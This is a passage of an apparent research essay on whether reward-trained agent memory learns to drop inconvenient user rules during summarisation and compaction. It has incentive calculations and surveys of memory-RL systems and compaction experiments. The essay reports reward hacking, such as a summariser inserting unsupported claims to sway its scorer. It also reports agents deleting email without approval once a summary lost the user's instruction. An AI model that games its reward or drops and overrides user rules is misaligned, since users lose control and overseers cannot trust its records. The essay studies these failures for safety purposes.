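A penalty can also change which kind of bad record earns the most reward. With the reader that asks 40% of the time by default, a false approval earns the most while Ld is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and about 0.34, plain omission earns the most, because the reader sometimes asks by default and so avoids some penalties. Keeping the rule earns the most only when Ld is above about 0.34. Trainers who saw false approvals disappear after adding a modest penalty could wrongly conclude that the writer had started to keep the rule.

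If the co-trained reader ignores the rule, the penalty is the same whether or not the rule is in memory, so at first it gives the writer no reason to keep the rule. The reader has to change too. Asking increases the reader's reward once Ld exceeds 0.30, and storing the rule for a reader that asks increases reward once Ld exceeds 0.32, provided that enough tasks carry no rule. If nearly every task carried the rule, the reader could always ask without needing the record.

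### Whether training would find the advantage

Reinforcement learning has to detect these differences in noisy results. Many methods calculate a normalised advantage, which is a reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts keep the rule and half omit it. With the first frozen reader, the average reward is 0.7475 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Omission then has an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.7475) / 0.43, or about 0.35. With the co-trained reader that ignores the rule, the advantage is 0.01 / 0.30, or about 0.03.

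That difference greatly affects how much experience training needs. It would take about 28 attempts with the frozen reader, and about 3,600 with the co-trained one, for the gap between keeping and omitting the rule to reach twice its standard error.

These figures assume that training pools many attempts before normalising rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used methods, normalises separately within each group of attempts at the same task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that when rewards are only 0 or 1, the agent learns nothing from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this happens in a group of G attempts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 43% for p = 0.9 and G = 8.

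An explicit deduction for storage changes this. In a group where every attempt succeeds, only storage now affects the reward, which is 1.00 for attempts that omit the record and 0.98 for attempts that store it. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a similar penalty on long answers, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A deduction of 0.02 then affects training about as much as a deduction of 0.2. In the inbox example with groups of eight, omission has an average advantage of about 0.93 in the all-success groups and about 0.4 overall, more than ten times the pooled figure. A deduction that looks negligible could therefore train a strong habit of dropping unrewarded records.

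The amplification depends on where the 0.02 comes from. If keeping the rule displaces a useful line and so lowers the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.88, the rewards are still 0 or 1, groups in which every attempt succeeds still contribute nothing to the update, and the average advantage is only about 0.02. Trainers can also avoid the effect by not dividing by the standard deviation, or by discarding groups in which every attempt succeeds. *DLER* (2025) offers some evidence that the choice of normalisation matters in practice. When training cut off long answers, accuracy declined under per-group normalisation but stayed stable when the researchers normalised across the whole batch. Li and colleagues sample one attempt per task instead of a group, and compare its reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

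### What weakens the signal

Most tasks may contain no rule of this kind. If one task in fifty does, the 28 attempts become 1,400 and the 3,600 become 180,000. Random grading errors matter less, because a grader that misgrades one result in ten lowers the frozen reader's advantage from 0.35 to about 0.27 without changing its direction.

The effect of delay depends on the training method. Zhang and colleagues give every memory edit the same advantage as the whole attempt, so delay adds noise but does not shrink the average signal. Li and colleagues multiply the weight of the final reward by a factor below 1 for each token between a summary and the end of the task. If that factor were 0.9999, a summary written 30,000 tokens before the end would receive about 5% of the credit. Their factor moves closer to 1 for longer responses, which limits this reduction.

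A starting model that nearly always keeps rules is a larger obstacle. Let q be the probability that the writer omits the rule, and suppose that training adjusts a single number z, the log-odds of omission. The slope of the expected reward with respect to z is then

q(1 − q) × gain from omission.

At q = 0.5, the first factor is 0.25. At q = 0.01, it is 0.0099, so the push toward omission is 25 times weaker, although the gain per omission is the same. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes how low-probability choices receive much weaker updates in policy-gradient training generally.

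When the writer very rarely omits the rule, most groups contain no omission to compare with keeping it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a model with one correct and one incorrect response, in which GRPO changes nothing until a group contains both a success and a failure. Similarly, omitting the rule can be compared with keeping it only once a group contains both. If the writer omits the rule once in a thousand attempts, about one in 125 groups of eight includes an omission.

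Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many such chances a run needs. They trained small language models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the model should switch to another. They could predict whether a model would learn to switch from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 10 such groups, a model had a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch. With 35 the odds were even, and with 80 the chance was nine in ten. When switching was too rare, training made it rarer still, because it kept rewarding the familiar tool.

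Taken at face value, the figure of 35 means that a writer that omits the rule once in a thousand attempts would need about 4,900 rule-bearing groups for even odds. The real number is probably higher. In the puzzles, the familiar tool never worked after the rule changed, but an inbox agent that keeps the rule still succeeds about six times in ten, so a win after an omission stands out less. The threshold also varied with learning rate, optimizer and model size.

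A large training run can still teach rare behaviour. Where no run learned to switch tools on the ordinary training budget, 15 of 20 runs did so with four or eight times as much training. Repeating the same problems also helped, so a small set of tasks that contain rules can provide many chances to learn if the trainers reuse it. The models also learned a general skill. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A writer could similarly learn to omit restrictions from common rules and then do the same with rare ones.

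Rarity also affects omission and distortion differently. In the example with the hesitant reader, a false approval earns 0.10 more than omission. But suppose the starting model omits the rule in one attempt in five and invents an approval in one in 100,000. Omission would reach 35 winning groups of eight after about 50 groups, while false approval would need almost half a million. Training would probably settle on omission long before the model invented an approval.

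The size of the reward is a poor predictor of when a behaviour will appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for an arbitrary feature, such as self-praise, to a grading model's score. The trained model began to exploit the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six settings. It never did in two others, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of the feature. The model exploited features sooner if they tended to accompany good answers early in training, even when the researchers varied the size of the bonus. By that standard, omission should be easy to discover with the frozen reader, because the odds of success are 9 to 1 without the rule and 1.6 to 1 with it.

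Earlier training can supply the behaviour that reinforcement learning then amplifies. Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. They then fine-tuned the others on worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Two of these models reached cheating rates of 80–90% during later training. The examples had passed a filter that kept every attempt with a passing test. Zhang and colleagues likewise fine-tune on successful attempts before reinforcement learning. In the inbox example with the first frozen reader, such a filter would raise the share of attempts without the rule from 50% to 59% before reinforcement learning began.

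### A reader that starts out obedient

If a co-trained reader obeys a stored rule with probability a and otherwise deletes at once, the writer gains 0.3a + 0.02 by omitting the rule. This gain is 0.305 at a = 0.95, 0.17 at a = 0.5, and 0.02 at a = 0, when the reader always ignores the rule. The gain at a = 0.95 is the same as with the frozen reader.

Whether the writer or the reader changes first depends on their starting habits. This calculation treats the writer's probability of omitting a rule, q, and the reader's probability of obeying, a, as separate, each trained through its own log-odds at the same learning rate. The push on the writer toward omission is q(1 − q)(0.3a + 0.02), and the push on the reader toward disobedience is 0.3(1 − q)a(1 − a). If the writer starts by omitting half the rules and the reader obeys 95% of the time, the writer's push is about eleven times as strong, so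 omission should spread while the reader stays largely obedient. If the writer starts by omitting only 1% of rules and the reader's obedience is the same, the reader's push is nearly five times as strong.

When a single model is both writer and reader, the two roles share weights, so training will be more complicated than this calculation. But the calculation suggests that a writer that starts out keeping rules carefully may not protect the user for long, because the reader then sees the rule in almost every attempt and has more chances to learn to ignore it.

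## Experiments that train memory on task reward

Researchers have trained many agents to write, compress and delete their own memories, almost always to make them better at their tasks. The results show how far a reward can change what a model stores. They provide much less evidence about how a model's memory treats rules that get in the way of the reward, because the training tasks, as the researchers describe them, include no such rules.

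### What the rewards measure

Li and colleagues' method, CompactionRL, has the simplest reward, a single score for task success that also applies to the summaries. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe a similar setup for Composer, a coding model from Cursor. At each compaction, the program adds a request of little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and Composer thinks in a scratch space before writing the summary.

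In both systems, the reader is trained along with the writer. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains the writer separately. Its Memory Manager reads each new piece of information from a conversation and chooses to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. A frozen Answer Agent then answers a question from the resulting memory, and the manager receives a reward if the answer exactly matches the expected one. The reward does not penalize length, so storing a rule does not directly lower it, but can raise it only if a question depends on that rule.

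Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, also train a writer for a frozen reader, but they add three terms to the reward for correct answers:

reward = correct answers + valid commands + β × compression + γ × content quality.

The second term is the share of memory commands that run without error. Compression is 1 minus the ratio of the memory's length to the original history's length. For the last term, another language model judges whether each change to the memory makes sense. The ablation study uses β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1 as its defaults.

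*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the most elaborate reward. In its system, AgeMem, a single model stores facts during a casual conversation, loses that conversation from its context, receives irrelevant messages, and then answers a question that requires the stored facts. The reward covers the answer, how efficiently the model uses its context, how relevant its stored entries are, and whether it updates or deletes any of them.

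Two other systems penalize the agent for using too much space. The small deduction in *Memory as Action* also applies to attempts that run past 40 steps. Zhang and colleagues call this a constraint violation, meaning a breach of resource limits rather than of users' instructions. *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts penalties for an overlong context, needlessly repeated tool calls and malformed calls. Its agent can move full records into an outside store and keep only a short summary with an index to them. The system prompt and the task instruction always stay in the context, so the agent cannot lose a rule that the user states there.

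| System | Writer | Reader | Reward terms | Length or context penalty | Binding rules in training tasks | Rule retention measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompactionRL | GLM-4.7-Flash, GLM-4.5-Air | Co-trained, same model | Task success | None | None described; tasks have software requirements | Only as graded fidelity to requirements |
| Composer | Composer | Co-trained, same model | Final reward for the attempt | None described | Not stated | No |
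| Memory-R1 | Llama and Qwen models, 3B–14B | Frozen while the writer trains | Exact answer | None | None described | No |
| Mem-α | Qwen3-4B | Frozen | Answers, valid commands, compression, content quality | Yes, through compression | None described | No |
| AgeMem | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Co-trained, same model | Answer, context use, memory quality | Yes | None described | No |
| Memory as Action | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B | Co-trained, same model | Task success | 0.1 for exceeding a limit | None described | No |
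| MemexRL | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Co-trained, same model | Task success minus penalties | Yes, above 8,000 tokens | None described | No |

A rule is "binding" here if the agent could succeed more often by breaking it. A requirement that the tests check is not binding in this sense, because forgetting it makes the agent fail. In a question-answering task there is little for a rule to forbid, since giving an answer is the agent's only action that matters.

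### How strongly training changes memory

Training with CompactionRL raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 59.8% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The baseline was the same model using compaction without this training.

That gain comes from learning both to write summaries and to work from them. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues ran the variant that leaves summary tokens out of the update. It reached 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so rewarding the summaries directly added only 1.9 of the 6.6 points, a difference within the spread between evaluation runs. On Terminal-Bench, the variant reached 21.7%, and nearly all of the full method's improvement depended on training the summaries. The pattern was the same for the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash.

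Results depend on the training method as well as the reward. Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with their version of an earlier method, SUPO, which gives all parts of an attempt equal credit for the final result. SUPO raised the SWE-bench Verified score by only 2 points and left the Terminal-Bench score unchanged. An incentive to drop rules could likewise have a large effect under one method and almost none under another.

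Mem-α gives the clearest evidence that reward changes what the memory writer does, because the writer is the only part of the system that is trained. The average score over seven datasets rose from 0.389 with the untrained writer to 0.642 with the trained one. The trained writer also stored about twice as much, an average of 7,900 tokens instead of 3,900, even though the reward included a small bonus for compression.

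Yu and colleagues report similar gains from training AgeMem, whose average score over five benchmarks rose from 33.4% to 42.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.6% to 54.3% with Qwen3-4B. They also had a language model grade how closely the stored entries matched the facts needed for each question. With Qwen2.5-7B, this grade rose from 0.364 to 0.533 under the full reward and to 0.479 when they rewarded only the answer, so about two-thirds of the improvement needed no special reward for memory. However, the grade measures relevance to the coming question, so a memory that faithfully kept a user's unrelated rules would score poorly.

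In MemexRL, task success rose from 24.2% to 85.6% in a harder version of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, while the peak working context shrank by 43%. The trained agent compressed its context about half as often as before training and retrieved stored records six or seven times per task instead of once. Zhang and colleagues report that their 14-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of a model 16 times larger with about half the average context.

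Reinforcement learning does not account for all of these gains. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, a language model judged 62.7% of the answers from the best Llama version of Memory-R1 to be correct. Mem0, a memory system that relies on prompts, scored 45.7% with the same base model. A version of Memory-R1 trained only to imitate examples from GPT-5 scored 58.8%, which is 13.1 points of the 17-point improvement over Mem0. These scores also reflect the training of the Answer Agent, which Yan and colleagues trained separately.

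Reward training doesn't consistently lengthen or shorten memories either. CompactionRL's summaries grew longer during training when their tokens were included in the update, and shrank when they weren't. No reward acted directly on the summaries that shrank, but the same weights produce the actions and the summaries, so training on actions evidently changed how the model summarised.

Composer's summaries average about 1,000 tokens. Cassano and Rush compared them with summaries from a carefully tuned prompt, which listed nearly a dozen kinds of content to preserve and produced more than 5,000 tokens. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer's summaries halved the error that compaction introduced. But they leave out most of what the longer summaries held, and the benchmark score reflects only the losses that affected the task. A user's rule could therefore be lost without changing the score.

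### Records that earn no reward

Some of these rewards penalize storage in the way the inbox calculation assumed. AgeMem's storage score is the fraction of entries that are high-quality, as judged by a language model that is given the coming question and its expected answer. An agent that has stored four useful facts scores 1. If it also stores a user's rule that has no bearing on the question, the score drops to 4/5. Storage makes up a third of the memory reward, which therefore falls by about 0.07. The effect on the total reward depends on the weight that the trainers give to memory, but at a weight of 1 it would be more than three times the 0.02 in the inbox example.

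AgeMem also gives the full maintenance reward whenever the agent updates or deletes at least one entry, whatever the entry contains. Yu and colleagues intended this to clear out stale information. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B deleted nothing. After training, they averaged 0.08 and 0.22 deletions per task, respectively. These counts don't show whether the deleted facts were stale or ones the user still needed.

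Even a small reward for short memories can do a lot of damage. When Wang, Takanobu and colleagues raised the weight on this reward (the compression weight β) from 0.05 to 0.2, the average score fell from 0.642 to 0.525. The writer also nearly emptied its memory on some tasks, all of which require stored labelled examples so that the reader can classify new ones.

| Dataset | Memory at β = 0.05 | Memory at β = 0.2 | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.2 |
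|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-C | 4,000 tokens | 400 tokens | 0.666 | 0.558 |
| NLU | 6,500 tokens | 800 tokens | 0.658 | 0.176 |
| PubMed | 12,300 tokens | 400 tokens | 0.545 | 0.401 |

This forgetting increased the total reward on TREC-C but reduced it on NLU. The TREC-C histories average about 3,900 tokens, so at β = 0.2 the shorter memory gained roughly 0.18 in compression reward and lost 0.11 in correct answers. On NLU, where the histories average about 6,100 tokens, it gained 0.19 and lost 0.48, so an optimal writer would have kept the NLU examples. Perhaps the writer learned to store little because that increased the reward on TREC-C, then did the same on tasks where it was harmful. A writer that learned brevity where nothing important was at stake might likewise drop a rule that it had good reason to keep.

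Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CMI-Mem* that when trainers score a memory only by its answers to a sample of questions, information those questions don't cover receives little or no learning signal. Their experiment offers some support. They trained a Qwen3-4B model to write the memory and used the same stronger model throughout to answer questions from it.

Training on answers alone raised overall accuracy from 53.3% to 56.5%, but accuracy on questions about users' preferences fell from 70.4% to 59.3%. In a second design, whose entries link back to the original conversation, the same training lowered preference accuracy from 63.0% to 40.7% and overall accuracy slightly. The percentages fit a set of 27 preference questions, which would mean losses of three and six questions. Chance could easily explain the first loss and might explain the second. Indifference predicts a drop in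 preference accuracy if the training questions seldom concern preferences, but these losses involve too few questions to establish it.

Questions about updated facts are closer to user corrections, but results on them were inconsistent. Training on answers raised accuracy on these questions from 54.1% to 62.3% in the first design and lowered it from 65.6% to 60.7% in the second. Mem-α provides no evidence on this point because its training left out conflict resolution, the skill of revising a memory when new evidence contradicts it. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues considered the available tests of that skill too artificial.

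### Gaming the reward for a summary

The best-documented case of a memory writer exploiting its reward comes from LinkedIn. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to summarise what the site knows about a member, including their profile, work history and job searches. A larger frozen model scores the summary by using it to predict whether the member will apply for a particular job.

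Arora and colleagues tried several rewards. One checked whether the prediction was right. Another depended on the scorer's confidence, measured as the log-probability it gave to "yes" minus the log-probability it gave to "no", with the sign reversed if the member did not apply. The confidence reward produced what they call a "selection effect", in which summaries concentrated on the member's recent activity, which moved the prediction most, and left out much of the information from other sources.

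These summaries also began to include claims aimed at the scorer. In one synthetic example, the summary lists the member's preferred kinds of job, followed by the claim that the "relevance score for these job types is extremely high", although a work history contains no relevance scores. A language-model judge, checked by human annotators, rated the confidence-trained summaries at 84.7% for accuracy and 75% for conciseness, compared with 89.5% and 94% for summaries trained on correct predictions.

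The researchers limited the reward to between −4 and 6, which may partly explain this. In half of the training cases, the member had applied for the job. A summary that always made the scorer extremely confident of an application would earn 6 in half the cases and lose 4 in the other half, for an average of +1. A summary that left the scorer undecided would average 0. An informative summary could still earn more than either, but overstatement would earn more on average than expressing uncertainty.

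The model found other ways to raise its score. Without a length limit, its summaries grew rapidly, since a longer text is more likely to include something that helps the prediction. It also added paragraphs listing jobs the member might like, which the member's data did not always support. The researchers stopped the growth by penalizing summaries longer than 150 tokens, and they deducted 1 from the reward for any summary of more than one paragraph.

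None of this is concealment, which requires a record that would lower the reward if someone read it, such as an admission that the agent had deleted the wrong file. The model omitted details because they hardly affected the scorer's confidence, and there is no indication that including them would have lowered its score. To test whether an omission is concealment, one could put the detail back into the summary. If the reward falls by no more than it would for a neutral sentence of the same length, the detail was merely unhelpful. The claim about relevance is more worrying, because it shows a trained writer adding unsupported statements that influence its scorer. But these statements describe a member's interests and hide nothing about the writer's own conduct.

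A writer might also game a memory reward by storing the same fact several times, so that a search is more likely to find it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues penalize duplicate entries and overlong memories during training. These penalties are sensible precautions, but they aren't evidence that the writer had been repeating entries. Duplicates don't conceal a record, although they can crowd one out when space is short.

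### When forgetting costs success

Training on task success could also make memory more faithful, since an agent that forgets a failed approach or a tested requirement can lose its reward.

The most direct evidence is in an appendix to CompactionRL, where Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 0 to 5. They compared their model with one that was trained with reinforcement learning on tasks without compaction and used compaction only during the test. The comparison covered 79 software tasks on which at least one of the models compacted its history.

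| What the summary preserves | Trained without compaction | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements and constraints | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Valid next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |

The overall difference was 0.22 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.42). The share of scores between 0 and 2 fell from 22.2% to 11.9%. The improvement for requirements is encouraging, but the improvement for failures is only 0.10, and Li and colleagues give no separate confidence interval for it.

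The comparison has three limitations. It doesn't include the model before reinforcement learning, so both models could have become worse at preserving failures, with CompactionRL declining less. Each model also summarised its own attempts, so one may have had easier histories to summarise. Finally, the constraints in these tasks mostly describe what a correct program must do, so forgetting one tends to lower the reward.

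The prompt may also have kept both models from dropping requirements more often. The full version in the appendix does more to protect rules than the short description in the main text suggests, because it shows the writer the original task again and asks for errors, decisions and "all user messages and explicit asks". Both models received this prompt, so it can't explain the difference between them.

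Some poor summaries listed a task as complete because tests had passed, even though the program still violated an explicit requirement. Others recorded a failure with the wrong diagnosis. These errors would look self-serving in another setting. But in one attempt, the model trained without compaction reported an old database failure as current, and the agent kept working on a problem it had already solved. That error made the agent look worse than it was, which suggests that it came from confusion rather than self-flattery.

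Individual examples from other systems are consistent with this. Cassano and Rush reproduce a summary that Composer wrote while adapting the video game *Doom* to run on an unusual processor, a task that took it 170 turns. In a section on what was still broken, Composer noted that the required image file never appeared in tests. It also warned that one of its own changes "can hide bugs" and kept the user's instruction to use a particular source file. Composer needed this information to finish the task, which it eventually did. Cursor chose the example from a successful run, so it shows that reward-trained agents can record failures candidly in their summaries, but not how often they do.

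In one example from Yan and colleagues, a user named Andrew had adopted a dog called Buddy and later mentioned a second dog, Scout. The untrained manager treated this as a contradiction, deleted two entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager combined the facts in a single entry. In a second example, the untrained manager deleted three entries about a woman's allergies and her fondness for animals, while the trained one updated two of them. Training seems to have made the manager less likely to delete old entries. This would protect a rule from careless deletion, but it might do harm after a real correction if the manager kept the false statement alongside the true one.

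All of these improvements concern information that helps the agent succeed, so the theory of incentives to forget and the optimistic view predict them equally well. The two make different predictions about a rule that makes success less likely, such as an instruction to wait for approval. The training described here could plausibly teach a writer to be thorough, in which case it might keep such a rule out of habit, or to keep only what is useful, in which case it might drop the rule.

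### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have trained a memory writer on task reward and compared how well it retained burdensome rules, mistakes or corrections before and after training. None of the systems in the table was tested this way. So whether reward-trained agents learn to forget such records remains untested in the setting where the theory applies most directly.

Task scores cannot show whether reward-trained agents learn to forget, omit or distort what they store, because a harmful omission can raise the scores. In the inbox example with the obedient frozen reader, a writer that learned to always drop the rule would raise success from about 62% to 90%, which would look like better memory management in a table of results.

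Memory-R1 and Mem-α come close to what a test of steering needs because their readers are frozen, but those readers only answer questions. They can't take an action that would raise reward but break a stored rule, so omitting a rule would not increase the writer's reward. The readers in CompactionRL, Composer and MemexRL do take consequential actions, but they are trained along with the writer. If they broke more rules, it would be unclear whether the writer had learned to omit the rules or the reader had learned to ignore them.

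In *Memory as Action*, Zhang and colleagues let the agent delete earlier steps by number and write a note in their place, so each deletion can be identified. Researchers could label the deleted steps and check whether training makes the agent remove its own errors more often than successes of the same age and length. The code and datasets are public. Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because failed searches are often the least useful part of a history.

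A direct test could add one rule to each of a large set of agent tasks. Some rules would lower the chance of success, some would raise it and some would leave it unchanged, and all would be matched for length and position. The experimenters would save copies of the model that writes the memory throughout training and have every copy summarise the same fixed histories rather than its own attempts. They would count how many rules of each kind appear in the summaries. They could test notes about mistakes and user corrections in the same way.

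If indifference explains the omissions, neutral rules should disappear more often than helpful ones as training proceeds. If steering also occurs and the writer has learned to tell the rules apart, rules that lower reward should disappear more often than neutral ones. A writer that had learned to omit restrictions in general would drop all three kinds, which could be detected by checking whether it drops rules more often than equally long facts that aren't restrictions. Giving the summaries to a frozen reader would show whether the omissions change an agent's behavior.

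Such an experiment needn't be especially large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in retention from 90% to 80%, the experimenters would need about 200 summaries from each copy of the writer for each kind of rule. Many laboratories could also do the training. Li and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models in 15 hours on 64 processors.

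## Experiments on rules lost in summaries

Nobody appears to have run such a test, but in 2026 several groups published related experiments on models that were already trained. They gave a model a long history containing a rule, had it write a summary, and checked whether the summary still contained the rule. The results show how often rules disappear and what a reader of the summary does without them. The experiments don't compare models trained on different rewards, so any link to training has to be inferred from the pattern of missing rules.

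### What the reader does without the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, built nine tasks in which an agent reads a rule early on and needs it much later. One rule forbids sending email to anyone outside the company. The agent gets the rule through the conversation or its memory rather than the system prompt, because many systems keep the system prompt word for word. The agent then does harmless work, and a model compacts the history. Next, the user asks for something the rule forbids and supplies everything the agent needs to do it. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address.

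The main experiment covered seven models and 1,323 runs, including runs with no rule and tests of attacks and a defence. No model broke the rule in the 189 runs that kept it in full view. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of another 189 runs. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

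Agents broke the rule only in runs where the summary had lost it, as judged by a language model. They broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where it was lost and in none of the 90 where it survived. These counts include runs in which an attacker tried to get the rule removed. In a separate check of 81 compaction runs, three models voted on whether the rule had survived, and the violation rates were 40% when it was lost and 0% when it survived.

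Chen also edited summaries directly, which is better evidence of cause. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when it worked from a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule when it had the full 5,900-token history, so the length of that history did not cause the violations.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for five organisational rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. This gap could arise even if summaries lost both kinds of rule equally often. Models often refuse to disclose a social security number without being told, so losing that rule changes little. In the formula for the inbox example, a and b are then nearly equal, and a writer would gain almost nothing by omitting the rule.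 A model doesn't learn one company's spending limit from its general training, so omitting that limit can change what the reader does.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a real version of the inbox example, modelled on the February incident. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going, without ever approving a deletion. No agent deleted anything before the summary. Afterwards, agents deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had lost the instruction.

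The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because they came from 20 summaries, each continued five times. The instruction survived in only five of those summaries. Its absence explains only some of the deletions. When the researchers restated the instruction straight after the summary, agents still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions, in one case after the agent itself wrote a statement resembling approval. The summaries may also have misled agents in other ways. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting email, when the original task was to suggest deletions.

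These results give rough real values for a and b in the earlier formula. Agents left the email alone in 23 of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the instruction, and in 47 of the 75 whose summary had lost it. With a at 0.92, b at 0.63 and the other numbers unchanged from the invented example, omitting the rule gains the writer about 0.11. That is about a third of the gain with a reader that never asks unless told to, but more than five times the penalty for storing the line. Readers like these agents could therefore give a writer trained on task success an incentive to omit the rule.

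### How many rules survive

To measure retention more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules and inserted each at the start of histories about 100,000 tokens long. The histories came from ordinary chats, tool-using agents and long research tasks. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each summary still included the rule, and its judgments matched a human's on all 50 summaries the human checked.

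Average retention was 17%, but this figure combines very different methods. One method keeps only the last five turns, and another deletes less informative words. Neither writes a summary, and both kept almost no rules. Averaged separately, the published results are about 9% for the open models and 50% for GPT-5.4-mini, which summarised longer histories. GPT-5.4-mini's results ranged from 7% to 98%, depending on the history and the prompt.

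An inserted rule may be easier to lose than a real one, since nothing else in the history refers to it. The researchers therefore also tested the methods on 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, using records of coding agents working on those issues. Most methods kept more of these constraints than of the inserted rules, partly because agents sometimes repeated a constraint while they worked, but the best method still kept only 28.6%.

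Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) used 20 real files of standing instructions for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running Claude Code's compaction command, had to halve the text while keeping every safety rule word for word. It kept 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five.

Lack of space could account for much of this. If each round halved the text, only about 3% of it would remain after five rounds, and rules would have survived better than the text overall. The researchers also cut off any summary that exceeded its limit before scoring it, so a rule near the end could count as lost even though the model had written it. The exact rate is also uncertain, because the paper's discussion of its limitations gives 19–42% for a single round, while its main results give 45–53%.

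After one round of this experiment, Sonnet had kept 83% of procedures, such as the command for running tests, but only 53% of safety rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues found much the same gap when a program kept the first half of each file, which preserved 82% of procedures and 50% of rules. Sonnet's gap therefore doesn't clearly support indifference, even though a writer that cares only about success should favour procedures, because they help an agent finish its task.

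The scoring may be responsible. Keeping the last half instead preserved 80% of procedures and 58% of rules. The two halves don't overlap, so most items should survive in only one, and the rates for the two halves should add up to about 100% for each type of item. They add up to 108% for rules but 162% for procedures. The automatic test looked for an item's key words, so it probably counted many procedures as preserved because their key words also appeared elsewhere in the file.

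*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked rules through much longer tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a program it can run but not read, plus the documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Three rules forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting anything derived from the original or wrapped around it. These rules constrain the agent, because copying the original can pass the tests with little work. They appear once, in the user's first message, and each summary replaces the whole history, so a rule stays in the agent's context only as long as each new summary repeats it.

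On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The number missing varied greatly between models.

| Model | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

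Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to compounding, since each new summary starts from an earlier one that may already have lost a rule. But the pooled averages probably exaggerate the rise, because the later ones come mostly from the models that lose the most rules. With the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Opus 4.6 about five. The judging seems sound. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts, and in most disagreements the judge had credited a summary with a rule that the researcher could not find.

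### Differences between writers

A model that breaks a rule after compaction may have written a poor summary or acted badly on a good one. Chen separated these two causes by having three models act on each other's summaries, with 15 runs per combination on the organisational rules. The percentages are violation rates.

| Writer of the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
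|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries. When it was given a summary by either of the other models, it broke the rule in about half of the runs. Each column keeps the acting model fixed, like a test with a frozen reader. Chen concludes that violations depend on which model wrote the summary and not on which model acts on it. This is a little too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude did.

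How each developer trained its model may not explain these differences, because the models also differ in size, data and much else. A model's results can also change with the instructions it gets for writing summaries. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in the main experiment, but it did in 70% of 20 runs when Chen used the summarising component of LangMem, a software library for agent memory.

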